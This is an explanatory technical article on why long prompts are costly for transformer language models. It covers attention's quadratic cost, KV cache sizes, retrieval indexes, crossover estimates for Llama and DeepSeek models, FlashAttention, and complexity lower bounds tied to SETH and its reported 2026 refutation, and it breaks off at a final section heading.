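# The cost of long prompts: quadratic attention and the choice between rereading a text and indexing it once

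## What happens when a model reads a long prompt, and what does an index do instead?

Large language models are programs that compute which words are likely to follow a given text. To get answers about documents that were not part of a model's training, users usually put the text into the prompt, the input sent with each request. A user with many questions about the same documents can send the full documents every time, or process them once and then send only the parts relevant to each question. Sending the full documents repeats a large amount of computation, but extracts take preparation and may leave out something that matters.

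Suppose a company services industrial pumps and keeps twelve manuals totaling 500,000 tokens. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, which can be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts one token at about four characters or three quarters of an English word, though the count for the same text varies with the model and the language. The manuals are therefore about 375,000 words long. Technicians send questions all day, such as "How often does the intake filter of the P-40 need changing?"

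*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) describes this situation more generally as a stream of diverse queries about one body of text. Its example is the chipmaker AMD's 2022 annual report, which is almost 100,000 tokens long. An analyst might ask for a single fact from the report, a calculation over several of its figures, or a poem based on it.

### The whole text in every prompt

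In long-context prompting, the software puts all twelve manuals in the prompt, followed by the technician's question. The manuals, the question and the answer must together fit in the context window, the most tokens the model can handle at once. A window of a million tokens is large enough.

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents it. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer has two main parts. The feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. Only the attention part moves information from one token to another. In "Remove the filter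 from the housing and rinse it", for example, attention lets the vector for "it" pick up information from "filter".

For this purpose the layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors. The query represents the token as the one the layer is currently working on. The key represents it as a candidate for comparison with other tokens' queries. The value holds the information that the token contributes if the comparison comes out high. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

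softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, holding the queries, keys and values. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A high dot product means that the key matches the query well. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps these scores in a manageable range. If the entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries produce larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores make the next step, the softmax, nearly insensitive to small changes, which hampers training. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, giving each token positive weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average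 of the values.

A real layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads of width 64 per layer, for a total attention width of 512. The number under the square root is the width of one head, which is 64 in this model.

One restriction matters for everything that follows. In a model that writes text from left to right, a token may use itself and the tokens before it, but none that come after. Take the four-word instruction "Replace the worn seal", and count each word as one token:

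| Token | Keys that its query meets | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Replace | 1 |
| the | Replace, the | 2 |
| worn | Replace, the, worn | 3 |
| seal | Replace, the, worn, seal | 4 |
| Total | | 10 |

Suppose that the four scores in the row for "seal" are 1, 0, 2 and 1 after scaling. The softmax turns them into weights of about 0.20, 0.07, 0.53 and 0.20. More than half of what "seal" takes from this layer then comes from "worn", which is sensible for a model that has to keep track of which seal the sentence is about. (The scores are made up. In a real model they result from training.)

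Jurafsky and Martin draw the same count as a grid of four rows and four columns. A simple implementation computes all 16 cells in one matrix multiplication, then sets the six that involve later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. This leaves ten comparisons. Eight tokens need 36, so doubling the text takes between three and four times as many comparisons, and for long texts the growth approaches the square of the length. The 500,000 tokens of the manuals need about 125 billion comparisons in every head of every layer that uses full attention, where each token can use all earlier ones.

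### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Before a model writes anything, it processes the prompt in a pass called the prefill phase. Each layer handles the prompt's tokens in parallel, and the pass ends with the first token of the answer, as *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes. For a long request, prefill takes up most of the time to first token (TTFT), the delay between when the technician sends the request and when the answer begins to appear.

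In the decode phase that follows, the model appends the new token to the text, runs that one token through the layers to get the next, and repeats until the answer is complete. Processing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recomputing those for half a million tokens at every step would be wasteful. Because no token can use anything that comes after it, its keys and values stay the same however much text follows. The system therefore stores them during prefill in the KV cache (K for keys, V for values) and looks them up during decode.

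A chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, while its memory bandwidth limits decode attention. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains the difference by the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Every chip has a critical value, its peak arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth, below which its arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. Prefill lies above this value because the chip uses each weight it fetches on many tokens at once. Decode attention lies far below it because the chip fetches a great deal of stored data to produce a single token. Serving many users together lets them share each fetch of the weights, but each request normally needs its own KV cache.

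A long prompt thus slows down the answer as well as the wait before it. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15 GB cache for Qwen-3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, at a context of a million tokens. The hardware must load the whole cache again for every token of the answer, which is comparable to loading the 17 billion parameters, or learned weights, that the model uses for each token. The cache for the manuals would be half as large, about 7.5 GB. An answer of 200 tokens would then require about 1.5 terabytes of memory traffic for the cache alone, even if the answer depends on only one line of one manual.

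Other models need far more space. *PrefillOnly* (2025) reports around 12 GB for 100,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* reports about 500 KB per token for the largest version of Llama 3.1. At those rates, 500,000 tokens would take up 60 GB in the 8B model and 250 GB in the largest. The gap is partly due to the precision of the stored numbers and partly to the design of the layers, since in some newer models only some layers keep a cache that grows with the text.

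When the next technician asks about a gasket, the simplest system has already discarded the cache, so prefill starts again from the first page of the first manual. It repeats exactly the same computation for the manuals, because they come before the question and their tokens cannot attend to it. A provider can avoid this by keeping the cache of a shared opening for later requests, which is called prompt caching or, in *Tutti* (2026), prefix caching.

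### A few passages found through an index

An index is a structure that software builds once from a text so that it can find relevant parts quickly later. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for AI-Generated Content* (2024) divides the common methods into two phases, encoding each item in a form that a computer can compare and then organising the results for efficient search.

For the pump manuals, a program might cut the text into passages of 300 words, or 400 tokens, which gives 1,250 passages. A separate and usually much smaller model, the encoder, turns each passage into an embedding, a single vector for the whole passage, whereas inside the transformer each token has its own vector. Developers train the encoder on texts that belong together, such as questions and the passages that answer them, so that the vectors of matching pairs end up closer together and those of other pairs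 further apart. The program stores the 1,250 vectors with their passages, and together these form the index.

When the question about the intake filter arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too. The software scores each passage by the dot product of its vector with the question's, or by the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. Attention matches queries with keys in a similar way, but it makes one comparison per pair of tokens in every head and layer, while this search makes only one per passage for the entire question. For large collections, an approximate nearest-neighbour index can find close vectors without checking every passage.

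The software then puts the ten best passages into a prompt with the question. The passages total about 4,000 tokens, 1/125 of the length of the manuals. The model processes this shorter prompt as before, with prefill, a KV cache and decode, and needs no modification.

This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, stored an embedding of each in a single index, and retrieved the best five or ten for each question during training. Most current systems place all the retrieved passages in one prompt, but theirs joined each passage to the question separately and combined the resulting predictions, giving more weight to the passages that the retriever had scored higher.

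An index can also represent a text by the words it contains, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call this older method "sparse" retrieval, and call retrieval with embeddings from a neural network "dense". In their worked example of sparse retrieval, the query "sweet love" has a cosine of 0.747 with the document "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?" but only 0.078 with "Sweet sorrow". The second document lacks "love", and "sweet" counts for little because it appears in three of the four documents in the collection. Matching by words works well for a part number like P-40, but it fails when a technician writes "filter" and the manual uses "strainer". Embeddings have a better chance of finding that match.

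### What the user pays once and what each question adds

Building the index means cutting the manuals into passages, computing 1,250 embeddings and storing them. This is done once, however many questions follow. Each question then requires encoding the question, searching the index, and running the model on about 4,000 tokens. Long-context prompting in its simplest form needs no such preparation, but the model processes the full 500,000 tokens for every question. After a hundred questions, the model has processed 50 million tokens of manual text, compared with 400,000 when it uses the index, which also requires the encoder to go through the manuals once. Token counts are only a rough guide to the computation required, since the encoder is smaller than the model and the work of attention grows faster than the length of the prompt.

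The user gives up completeness in exchange for smaller prompts. The program has to build the index before anyone knows the questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues face the same difficulty in their own method, which trains a compact KV cache for a text in advance and so has to prepare for queries that nobody has asked yet. In a passage index, the program decides beforehand where to cut the text and what each vector contains. The encoder also usually processes each passage in isolation. If a passage begins "Repeat this every 200 hours" and the procedure is in the previous passage, the vector contains no information about what "this" refers to.

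Suppose the P-40 manual lists an intake filter change every 500 operating hours, and a general chapter in another manual halves all service intervals at dusty sites. The general chapter mentions neither the P-40 nor filters, so when a technician at a quarry asks about the filter, the search returns the P-40 passage but not the general rule. The model answers 500 hours when the correct figure is 250, and nothing in its prompt would reveal the mistake. If all twelve manuals were in the prompt, the model could connect the two sentences through attention, though it might not.

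Some questions can't be answered from just the few nearest passages. Answering "Which of our manuals disagree about lubricants?" requires statements scattered across all twelve manuals, and so does writing a summary. The user can reduce the risk of missing relevant statements by retrieving more passages, but the model then has to read more text for each query. A hundred passages come to 40,000 tokens, and retrieving all 1,250 recreates the long prompt.

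## How does computation grow with prompt length, and when does the quadratic part dominate?

The twelve pump manuals contain 125 times as many tokens as ten retrieved passages, but reading them can take about a thousand times as much computation. During prefill, multiplying a token by the model's weights takes the same amount of computation wherever the token appears, while attention takes more the later it appears. In a short prompt, the weight multiplications account for nearly all the computation. Attention overtakes them at a length that depends on the model, between about 30,000 and 200,000 tokens for the models considered below.

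### Counting the operations

A good estimate of the computation needs only four numbers: the prompt length n, the number of parameters P the model uses per token, the number of layers L, and the combined width d of all attention heads in one layer. An operation is one addition or one multiplication.

Nearly every parameter is an entry in a matrix that the model multiplies by each token's vector. This requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token, or 2Pn for a prompt of n tokens.

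In attention, the token at position i meets i keys, including its own. A dot product across all heads of a layer runs over d pairs of numbers and takes 2d operations. Adding the matching value to the weighted average takes another 2d. The token therefore needs 4di operations in each layer. The positions from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2, which is close to n²/2 for a long prompt, so one layer needs about 2dn² operations and the whole model 2Ldn²:

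prefill operations ≈ 2Pn + 2Ldn²

The estimate leaves out the softmax, which takes about five operations per score, compared with 512 for the two multiplications by keys and values together in a head of width 128.

The two terms are equal when 2Pn = 2Ldn², which gives a crossover length of

n = P / (Ld)

The ratio of the attention term to the weight term is Ldn/P, which equals the prompt length divided by the crossover length. Attention therefore adds 10% to the weight computation at a tenth of the crossover length, and requires ten times as much computation as the weights at ten times that length.

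*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the same count per token, 2P + 2Lnd in the symbols used here. It also works out P for the standard dense transformer of the time (a dense model uses all its parameters for every token). Each layer has four attention matrices with d² weights each and two feed-forward matrices with 4d² each. That makes 12d² weights per layer and P = 12Ld² in total, so the two terms are equal at n = 12d. The paper leaves the attention term out of its estimates of training compute. Most of its models processed 1,024 tokens at a time, and at that length the attention term is small in any model with d much larger than 85.

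### Why other formulas give half this length

Many published formulas give the attention term as 4Ldn² because they include the comparisons that the causal mask rules out. This halves the crossover to 6d in the standard model. For the four-word instruction "Replace the worn seal", they include 16 comparisons instead of 10, and the masked share approaches one half as the text gets longer.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared three widely used formulas and found that the one by Kaplan and colleagues fits causal attention, while those of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) and Narayanan and colleagues (2021) include the masked half. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for writing code, counts the operations for the full table, then halves the total for the mask. *SLIM* (2026), a method for predicting how fast a server will answer, still uses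 the larger count to estimate prefill time. It divides that count by the chip's peak speed and by an efficiency factor calibrated to real performance, so that factor may correct for some of the double counting.

Estimates of the crossover also differ in how many weights they assume per layer, which can hide the effect of counting the masked half of attention. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the crossover at 8d, or about 64,000 tokens for a model of width 8,192. It counts the masked half too, but assumes three feed-forward matrices per layer, as many recent models have, which raises the weights per layer from 12d² to 16d². If the masked half were left out, the crossover for the same model would be 16d, or 131,000 tokens.

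The mask saves work only if the software skips the masked cells. The simple implementation computes the whole table before masking it, so it performs 4Ldn² operations. Busbridge and colleagues chose the smaller count because it is closer to best practice, and the figures below use it too.

### From a thousand to a million tokens in Llama 3.1 8B

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so the crossover comes at 8.03 billion / (32 × 4,096), or about 61,000 tokens. This is 15d, higher than in the standard model, because the feed-forward part is larger and P includes two big vocabulary tables. These tables add little computation in prefill because the model only looks up entries in one and uses the other just for the last token. Without them the crossover would be at 13d, or 53,000 tokens.

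| Prompt length in tokens | Weights (trillion operations) | Attention (trillion operations) | Attention relative to weights | Total cost after doubling the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.26 | 0.02 | × 2.03 |
| 4,000 | 64 | 4.2 | 0.07 | × 2.12 |
| 32,000 | 514 | 268 | 0.5 | × 2.69 |
| 61,000 | 980 | 975 | 1.0 | × 3.00 |
| 131,000 | 2,100 | 4,500 | 2.1 | × 3.36 |
| 500,000 | 8,000 | 66,000 | 8.2 | × 3.78 |
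| 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 262,000 | 16 | × 3.88 |

This model's context window holds about 131,000 tokens, so the last two rows show how much computation full attention would need in a model of the same shape with a larger window. Ten retrieved passages (4,000 tokens) take about 68 trillion operations, and the twelve manuals (500,000 tokens) would take about 74,000 trillion. The number of operations grows by a factor of about 1,100, nearly nine times the 125-fold increase in tokens.

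As the last column shows, doubling a prompt of 1,000 tokens roughly doubles the computation, and doubling a prompt at the crossover length triples it. The factor approaches four only for prompts many times longer than the crossover length, so the common claim that doubling a prompt quadruples the computation is not true in general. It does hold for attention alone. NVIDIA's *Co-Designing AI Model Attention for Fast, Interactive Long-Context Inference* states that doubling the input should roughly quadruple the running time of the attention kernel, the code that computes attention on the chip. The factor is smaller for short inputs, where fixed overheads take up much of the time.

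Many everyday prompts are far below the crossover. *Fast Forward* (Gautam, Gagrani and colleagues, 2026) lists average prompt lengths of about 3,900 tokens for programming, 1,800 for tool use and 2,300 for an agent acting in a simulated environment. When the researchers timed Llama 3.1 8B on a single Nvidia A100, time to first token grew roughly in proportion to prompt length for short and moderate prompts. They put the point where attention overtakes the feed-forward part at about 28,000 tokens, which is what the causal count gives for two feed-forward matrices per layer. Llama has three, which moves the point to 43,000.

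Timings of long prompts fit the formula well. *Token Sparse Attention* (Jo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured prefill with full attention on an A100, apparently with the same Llama model. It took 0.68 seconds for 8,000 tokens and 31.04 seconds for 128,000, so 16 times as many tokens took 46 times as long. The formula predicts a factor of 44, whereas purely linear growth would give 16 and purely quadratic growth 256. Dividing the number of operations by the time gives about 219 trillion per second for the short prompt and 213 trillion for the long one, so the number of operations explains nearly the whole difference in time. On a slower chip, the A6000, the factor was 38, but the timings of the short prompt varied by about 20%.

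In a test in *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), prefill of a million tokens with full attention took 908 seconds, or about 15 minutes.

### Larger models and mixture-of-experts models

The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 80 layers and a width of 8,192. Its crossover is at about 107,000 tokens, later than in the 8B model, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width while attention computation grows only in proportion to it. The 70B model needs almost nine times as many operations as the 8B model for the weights, but only five times as many for attention. A prompt of any given length still takes more computation in the larger model, but attention makes up a smaller share of the total.

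A mixture-of-experts model breaks this pattern. It splits the feed-forward part of a layer into many networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so P in the formula is the smaller number. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of decoding speed, lists 61 layers for this model, each with 128 heads of width 128. So d is 16,384, the same as in the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama, although the vectors that pass between DeepSeek's layers have only 7,168 entries.

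| Model | P (billions) | L | d | Crossover (tokens) | Attention relative to weights at 1,000 tokens | at 131,000 | at 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.03 | 32 | 4,096 | 61,000 | 0.02 | 2.1 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 80 | 8,192 | 107,000 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 126 | 16,384 | 196,000 | 0.005 | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 | 61 | 16,384 | 37,000 | 0.03 | 3.5 | 27 |

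DeepSeek V3 therefore reaches the crossover earlier than the smallest Llama model. The true figure is even lower, around 30,000 tokens, because each of its queries and keys has 64 extra entries that encode the token's position, which makes the dot products longer. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would wrongly give a crossover of 671,000 tokens. Experts reduce the computation for the weights but not for attention, so designers who adopt them have more reason to reduce attention's computation too.

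### What each token of the answer costs

During decoding, each new token takes 2P operations for the weights and 4Ldn for attention, because it attends to all n earlier tokens, whereas a token in the prompt attends to only half of them on average. The computation per new token therefore grows linearly with the length of the preceding text. The same applies to each token of a short question added to a prompt whose KV cache the provider has kept.

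With 131,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B needs about 16 billion operations for the weights and 69 billion for attention to produce one token. A 200-token answer takes about 17 trillion operations, a quarter of one percent of the operations in prefill. Yet Jo and colleagues measured 89 milliseconds per token at this length, so the answer takes about 18 seconds, more than half as long as the 31 seconds of prefill. The delay comes from fetching the weights and the KV cache from memory, the limit on decode described in the previous section.

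The size of the cache follows from the design of the model:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × L × key-value heads × head width × bytes per number × n

In the original transformer, every query head had its own key and value heads. The Llama 3 models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. The 8B model has 32 layers, each with 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads of width 128. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token, or about 131 KB, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A prompt of 128,000 tokens needs 16.8 GB, slightly more than the model's weights, which take up 16 GB at the same precision. Without grouping, the cache would be four times as large.

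The 70B model also has 8 key-value heads, but it has 80 layers, so each token takes 328 KB and 128,000 tokens take 42 GB. Eyuboglu and colleagues give 84 GB for this case, also at two bytes per number. That is twice the formula's result and would be correct for 16 key-value heads. For the 405B model, the formula gives 516 KB per token, which agrees with the figure of about 500 KB in the previous section.

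Grouping reduces how much data the chip has to store and fetch, but hardly changes the amount of arithmetic, since every query head still computes its own scores. In NVIDIA's measurements, going from one query head per key-value head to 64 changed the running time of prefill attention by less than 1%. In decode, each doubling of the group size roughly halved the running time, although with a 32,000-token cache the gains leveled off beyond 16 heads per group. DeepSeek V3 instead stores one compressed vector per token and layer, shared by all heads. By the dimensions in *LIMINAL*, this vector has 576 entries, including those for position. At two bytes per entry, the cache takes about 70 KB per token across all layers, which is less than Llama 3.1 8B needs, even though DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters.

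How far decode falls short of a chip's capacity depends on the attention design. *The economics of speculative decoding* (2026) puts Llama-style attention at about 8 operations per byte fetched when the model produces one token at a time. Nvidia's B200 chip can perform 281 operations in the time it takes to fetch a byte, about 35 times more than this attention step needs. DeepSeek's compressed attention performs about 240 operations per byte at long contexts, just below the chip's limit of 281. In models with experts, batching also increases the amount of data the chip must fetch, because different users' tokens need different experts. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where each token goes to 6 of 256 routed experts, a batch of 43 tokens can be expected to use about 164 different experts, and the chip has to fetch them all.

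The size of the cache also limits how many users one chip can serve at once. Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the peak throughput of an 8B Llama model on a single Nvidia H100, in total tokens per second across all users. It fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. For each context length, they loaded as many caches as fit in the chip's memory, then timed the generation of 128 tokens for each cache.

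The cache formula explains most of this drop. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, of which about 64 GB remain once the weights are loaded. That is enough for more than 400 users at 1,000 tokens of context, but only four at 120,000. Reading the full memory takes about as long in either case, so throughput should fall with the number of users, roughly a hundredfold. The measured drop is 77-fold, probably because other overheads already slow the chip when it serves hundreds of users. The caches were in place before timing began, so this drop comes from the linear growth of the cache and includes no prefill. The quadratic work of reading 120,000 tokens would take additional time.

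### What FlashAttention changes

A simple attention program writes the whole table of scores to memory, reads it back for the softmax, and then reads the resulting weights to multiply them by the values. At 131,000 tokens and two bytes per number, the table for a single head takes 34 GB. The 32 heads of one layer in Llama 3.1 8B would need more than a terabyte if the program kept all their tables at once.

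FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing this table. It splits the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into the small, fast memory on the chip, and works through the keys and values one block at a time. The softmax divides by a total over all scores, but until the last block, the program has only some of them. So for each query, FlashAttention keeps a running maximum score, a running total and a running weighted sum of the values. When a later block contains a higher score, the program scales the earlier total and weighted sum down to match.

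A program can process the made-up scores for "seal" from the previous section (1, 0, 2 and 1) in two blocks of two. It subtracts each block's highest score before raising e to a power, which keeps the numbers small and does not affect the weights. The first block has a maximum of 1 and a total of e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.37. The second has a maximum of 2 and the same total. To combine them, the program multiplies the first total by e⁻¹, because the first block's maximum is lower by 1, and adds the second total, which gives 0.50 + 1.37 = 1.87. The weight of "worn" is then 1/1.87 = 0.53, as before. The result is exact apart from rounding, however many blocks there are.

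With this method, the memory needed for attention grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square, and far less data travels between the chip and its main memory. The program can also skip any block in which the mask rules out every comparison, so the computation it actually performs falls by half, from 4Ldn² to 2Ldn².

The model still performs all the remaining operations, and How To Scale Your Model points out that their number is still quadratic in the length of the text. Jo and colleagues were already using FlashAttention when they measured 31 seconds for 128,000 tokens. Getting below 2Ldn² operations requires sparse or linear attention, which skips or replaces some of the comparisons and so changes what the model computes.

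## Is quadratic cost provably unavoidable?

No one has proved that attention must take quadratic time. The inputs and outputs of an attention head are tables with n rows, so a faster algorithm might compute the same averages, or nearly the same, without comparing every pair of tokens. Theorems proved between 2022 and September 2026 ruled this out only if an unproven hypothesis about logical formulas was true. In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic proved that hypothesis false.

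Theorems of this kind are conditional lower bounds, which say that if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm solves the problem in less than a stated running time. The proof shows how to use any faster algorithm to refute the hypothesis. These bounds concern only the exponent of the running time. An algorithm is truly subquadratic if its running time grows no faster than n^(2−c) for some fixed c > 0, as n^1.9 does. A method that makes attention a hundred times faster at every length is still quadratic, so no theorem in this section rules it out.

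### From logical formulas to pairs of vectors

In the k-SAT problem, a formula consists of clauses, each joining at most k variables or their negations with "or". The task is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the v variables satisfies every clause. Trying every assignment takes about 2^v steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that no algorithm is much faster when clauses are long: for every ε > 0, there is a clause length k at which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)v) steps. If true, it rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(0.99v) steps for every clause length.

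Richard Lipton's blog post *puzzling evidence* (2015) describes how Ryan Williams turned this into a question about vectors. For example, the variables in the formula (a or c) and (not a or d) and (not b or not c) can be split into two halves, {a, b} and {c, d}. Each choice of values for one half becomes a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if those values satisfy the clause and 1 if they do not. Setting a true and b false gives (0, 1, 0), and setting c false and d true gives (1, 0, 0). Their dot product is 0, which means that at least one half satisfies each clause, so the two choices together solve the formula. If c were true and d false, the second vector would be (0, 1, 1) and the dot product would be 1, because neither half satisfies the second clause.

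Splitting a formula's v variables in half yields two lists of N = 2^(v/2) vectors each. The orthogonal vectors problem asks whether some vector in one list has dot product 0 with some vector in the other. Checking every pair takes about N² = 2^v steps. An algorithm that needed only N^1.98 steps would solve the formula in 2^(0.99v) steps and refute SETH.

### From pairs of vectors to attention

Attention computes the dot product of every query with every key, so a fast attention algorithm could search two lists of vectors for matches, using one list as the queries and the other as the keys.

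Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) used this idea in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* to look for a pair whose dot product reaches a threshold t, a problem at least as hard as orthogonal vectors. In their simplest case, which leaves out the softmax's division, the output for a query is the sum of e^(C × dot product) over all keys, where C is a scaling factor. If no key reaches the threshold, the sum is at most n × e^(C(t−1)), where n is the number of keys. If at least one key does, the sum is at least e^(Ct). With C = 2 ln n, the second sum is at least n times the first, so reading the n outputs reveals whether a match exists.

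Duman Keles and colleagues proved that, under SETH, computing attention with the full softmax exactly takes essentially quadratic time, and so does any approximation that keeps the error in each output number below 100% of that number. This requirement is stricter than it sounds because some of the outputs in the proof are tiny. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) notes that the corresponding absolute error shrinks faster than any fixed power of n.

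*Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (Gupta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a boundary that Alman and Song (2023) found between easy and hard inputs. When all scores are small, a short polynomial such as 1 + x closely approximates the exponential eˣ. The program can then multiply the keys by the values first and apply the resulting small table to every query. The table's size does not depend on n, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the text. Larger scores need polynomials of higher degree, which make the tables grow quickly.

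For heads whose width is proportional to log n, Alman and Song's algorithm takes almost linear time if the entries of the queries and keys grow more slowly than √log n. If the entries reach that size, SETH implies that computing attention to high accuracy takes essentially quadratic time.

This boundary comes from the softmax. These proofs divide each dot product by the head width, so entries of size B produce scores of at most B². For one key to receive as much weight as n equally scored others combined, its score must be higher by ln n, which is 13.1 for the 500,000 tokens of the pump manuals. If B² grows more slowly than log n, no key can receive a noticeable share of the weight in a very long text. The fast algorithm therefore doesn't cover the case where the technician's answer depends on a single line.

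The hardness result only ruled out fast algorithms with errors below n^(−C) for some large constant C. As Haverbeck and colleagues point out, it did not rule out a linear-time algorithm with an error of n^(−100), which is exact for every practical purpose.

A September 2026 proof closed the gap. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 gives an error of at most 1/2 without any computation. The proof shows that, under SETH, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs, not even 0.49. A similar result holds for relative error below 100%. Both results apply at the boundary that Alman and Song had found.

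Their proof adds dummy keys to turn the softmax into a test of whether a query has a close partner. In a made-up example, suppose there are 1,000 genuine keys with value 1 and 1,000 dummy keys with value 0. Genuine keys score 0 if they are far from the query and 20 if they are close, while dummies score 10. If the query has one close partner, that key's weight is 22 times the weight of all the dummies together, and the output is about 0.96. Without a close partner, the output is about 0.00005. An approximation with an error of 0.4 still separates the two cases, and larger scores make the test work for any error below 1/2. Repeating the test with different distance thresholds finds a pair that is nearly the closest. Rubinstein had proved in 2018 that this approximate closest-pair problem takes essentially quadratic time if SETH holds.

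### Organizing the KV cache in advance

Someone with many questions about the same manuals could accept a slow first reading if every later question were fast. Haverbeck and colleagues extended their bound to this case. An algorithm receives the text's keys and values and may spend any polynomial amount of time, such as n³ steps, building a data structure before a query arrives. Under SETH, no such algorithm can answer every query in truly sublinear time (n^(1−c) steps for some fixed c > 0) and guarantee an error below 1/2. Ordinary decoding, which scans the cache, takes time proportional to n.

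A standard argument shows why preparation helps so little. Suppose preparing m keys took m³ steps and each query then took m^0.9. We could then search for a close pair between two sets of n vectors by splitting one set into n^(2/3) groups of n^(1/3) keys and using the other set as queries. Preparing one group would take n steps, so preparing all of them would take n^(5/3). Running all n queries against every group would take n × n^(2/3) × n^0.3, or about n^1.97. Both totals are below n², so the whole search would be truly subquadratic.

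Many practical methods only try to find the few keys that matter, which could be easier than approximating the output. Haverbeck and colleagues studied a version of this task in which one key is assumed to receive at least a fixed share of the attention, say 90%, and the goal is only to find a small set of keys that together receive that share. The same bound holds under SETH, even after polynomial-time preparation. Several close keys might divide the attention among themselves, so the proof uses a few copies of the key table and shifts each key at random. A single close key then very probably dominates in at least one copy.

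If these bounds held, every fast index over a KV cache would fail on some combination of text and question. They would still allow the passage index from the first section, because it offers no guarantee and can miss the general rule about dusty sites.

### The refutation of SETH

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. ETH states that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cv) steps for some fixed c > 0. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false as well. Anthropic then published its own proof. Lance Fortnow's post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for formulas with v variables and m clauses, for any fixed clause length k:

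(v + m)^O(1) × 2^O(v log log v / √log v)

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Apart from this factor, the exponent divided by v is log log v / √log v, which approaches zero as v grows. For every clause length, the running time therefore eventually falls below 2^(cv) for any fixed c > 0, including c = 0.99. The ratio declines very slowly. With natural logarithms and a constant of 1, it is 0.71 for a million variables and still 0.36 for 10^100.

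The algorithm won't make solving practical formulas any faster. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) examines a slower version from the same preprint and finds that its guaranteed running time stays above 2^v until the number of variables and clauses exceeds 2 to the power of about a billion. But SETH is a claim about arbitrarily large formulas, so an algorithm that helps only at enormous sizes is enough to refute it.

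The theorems about attention are still valid deductions, but their premise is false, so they don't prove anything about attention's running time. Computational Complexity also notes that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true, so attention may well require quadratic time for other reasons.

The refutation doesn't supply a faster attention algorithm either. The proofs turn a fast attention algorithm into a fast k-SAT algorithm, and no one has a way to do the reverse. A formula with 50 variables produces two lists of 33 million vectors each, all determined by a short list of clauses, but the vectors in an attention head need not come from any such formula. Fortnow similarly points out that the new algorithm does not speed up the traveling salesman problem, because rewriting it as 3-SAT adds too many variables.

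*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) recovers many other lower bounds using a weaker hypothesis from 1990. In its modern form, the hypothesis states that 3-SAT cannot be solved in 2^(v^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0. It doesn't restore the bounds for attention, because truly subquadratic attention would only give a k-SAT algorithm with a running time such as 2^(0.99v), which the hypothesis allows.

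### Orthogonal vectors as the new premise

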